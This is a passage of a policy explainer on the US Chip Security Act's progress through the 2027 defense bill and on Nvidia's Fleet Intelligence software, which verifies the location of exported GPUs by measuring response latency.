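Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed chips as a physicist, originally had a more ambitious plan. According to Reuters, he wanted regulators to require chips that report their location and won't start without a valid export license. He said Nvidia's chips already contained much of the tracking technology, and independent experts agreed. The chip itself would have had to enforce the start-up lock, though a single government would have controlled the lock.

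Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, so that officials can verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

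The definition covers any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would choose which mechanism to require, and one would be enough. If it chose audits, a company could comply without changing its chips.

The same provision limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. A guarantee processor that nobody has yet demonstrated on a data-center accelerator would be hard to justify under that wording. The requirement also covers only exported chips, so it would leave out the American data centers where companies train many of the largest models.

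Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects instead that periodic audits may not be surprise audits, and a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to inspections of tamper-evident casings.

The act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Congress was considering it as part of the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes:

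- In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defense bill, and Beijing called the chip curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).
- By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, as Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, explain.
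- In mid-November, Rehman wrote that negotiations over including the Chip Security Act were under way and that the final text should appear in December.
- On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed a group of bills restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). It is unclear whether the Chip Security Act is among them.

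#### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Before Congress acted, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialize in AI) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence tool to help prevent smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia will also send inspectors to some sites (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

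Fleet Intelligence is software, although the headline of Udinmwen's article calls it "hardware-level" tracking. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses data from servers and the delay in their communications to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

A chip's response time puts an upper limit on its distance from a server, because signals in optical fiber travel at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the chip answers the server's message within one millisecond, it can't be more than 100 kilometers away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer unless another machine answers in its place. To prevent that, the chip has to sign its answers with a secret key that nobody can copy, so even simple location checks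 depend on a small part of the fixed core.

Nvidia already has such keys in its chips. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) described an optional software update that would use the chips' confidential computing features to verify their location. Fleet Intelligence may work the same way, which would mean it uses an existing hardware core instead of adding one.

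Nvidia's location verification tool is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore, which are about a mile apart at the closest point. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

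As described, the tool reports on chips but doesn't stop them, which fits Nvidia's public opposition to kill switches during the H20 dispute. If a cloud company refuses to use the tool, Nvidia can decline to sell it more chips, but the chips it already has will keep working. Nvidia alone decides what the tool checks.

Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful about tracking in private than the industry was in public. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, the company had told Foster that his bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. This makes it harder for chipmakers to oppose tracking as impractical. It is much weaker evidence that a flexHEG is feasible, because tracking needs only a protected key and a way to exchange messages, which many chips already have.
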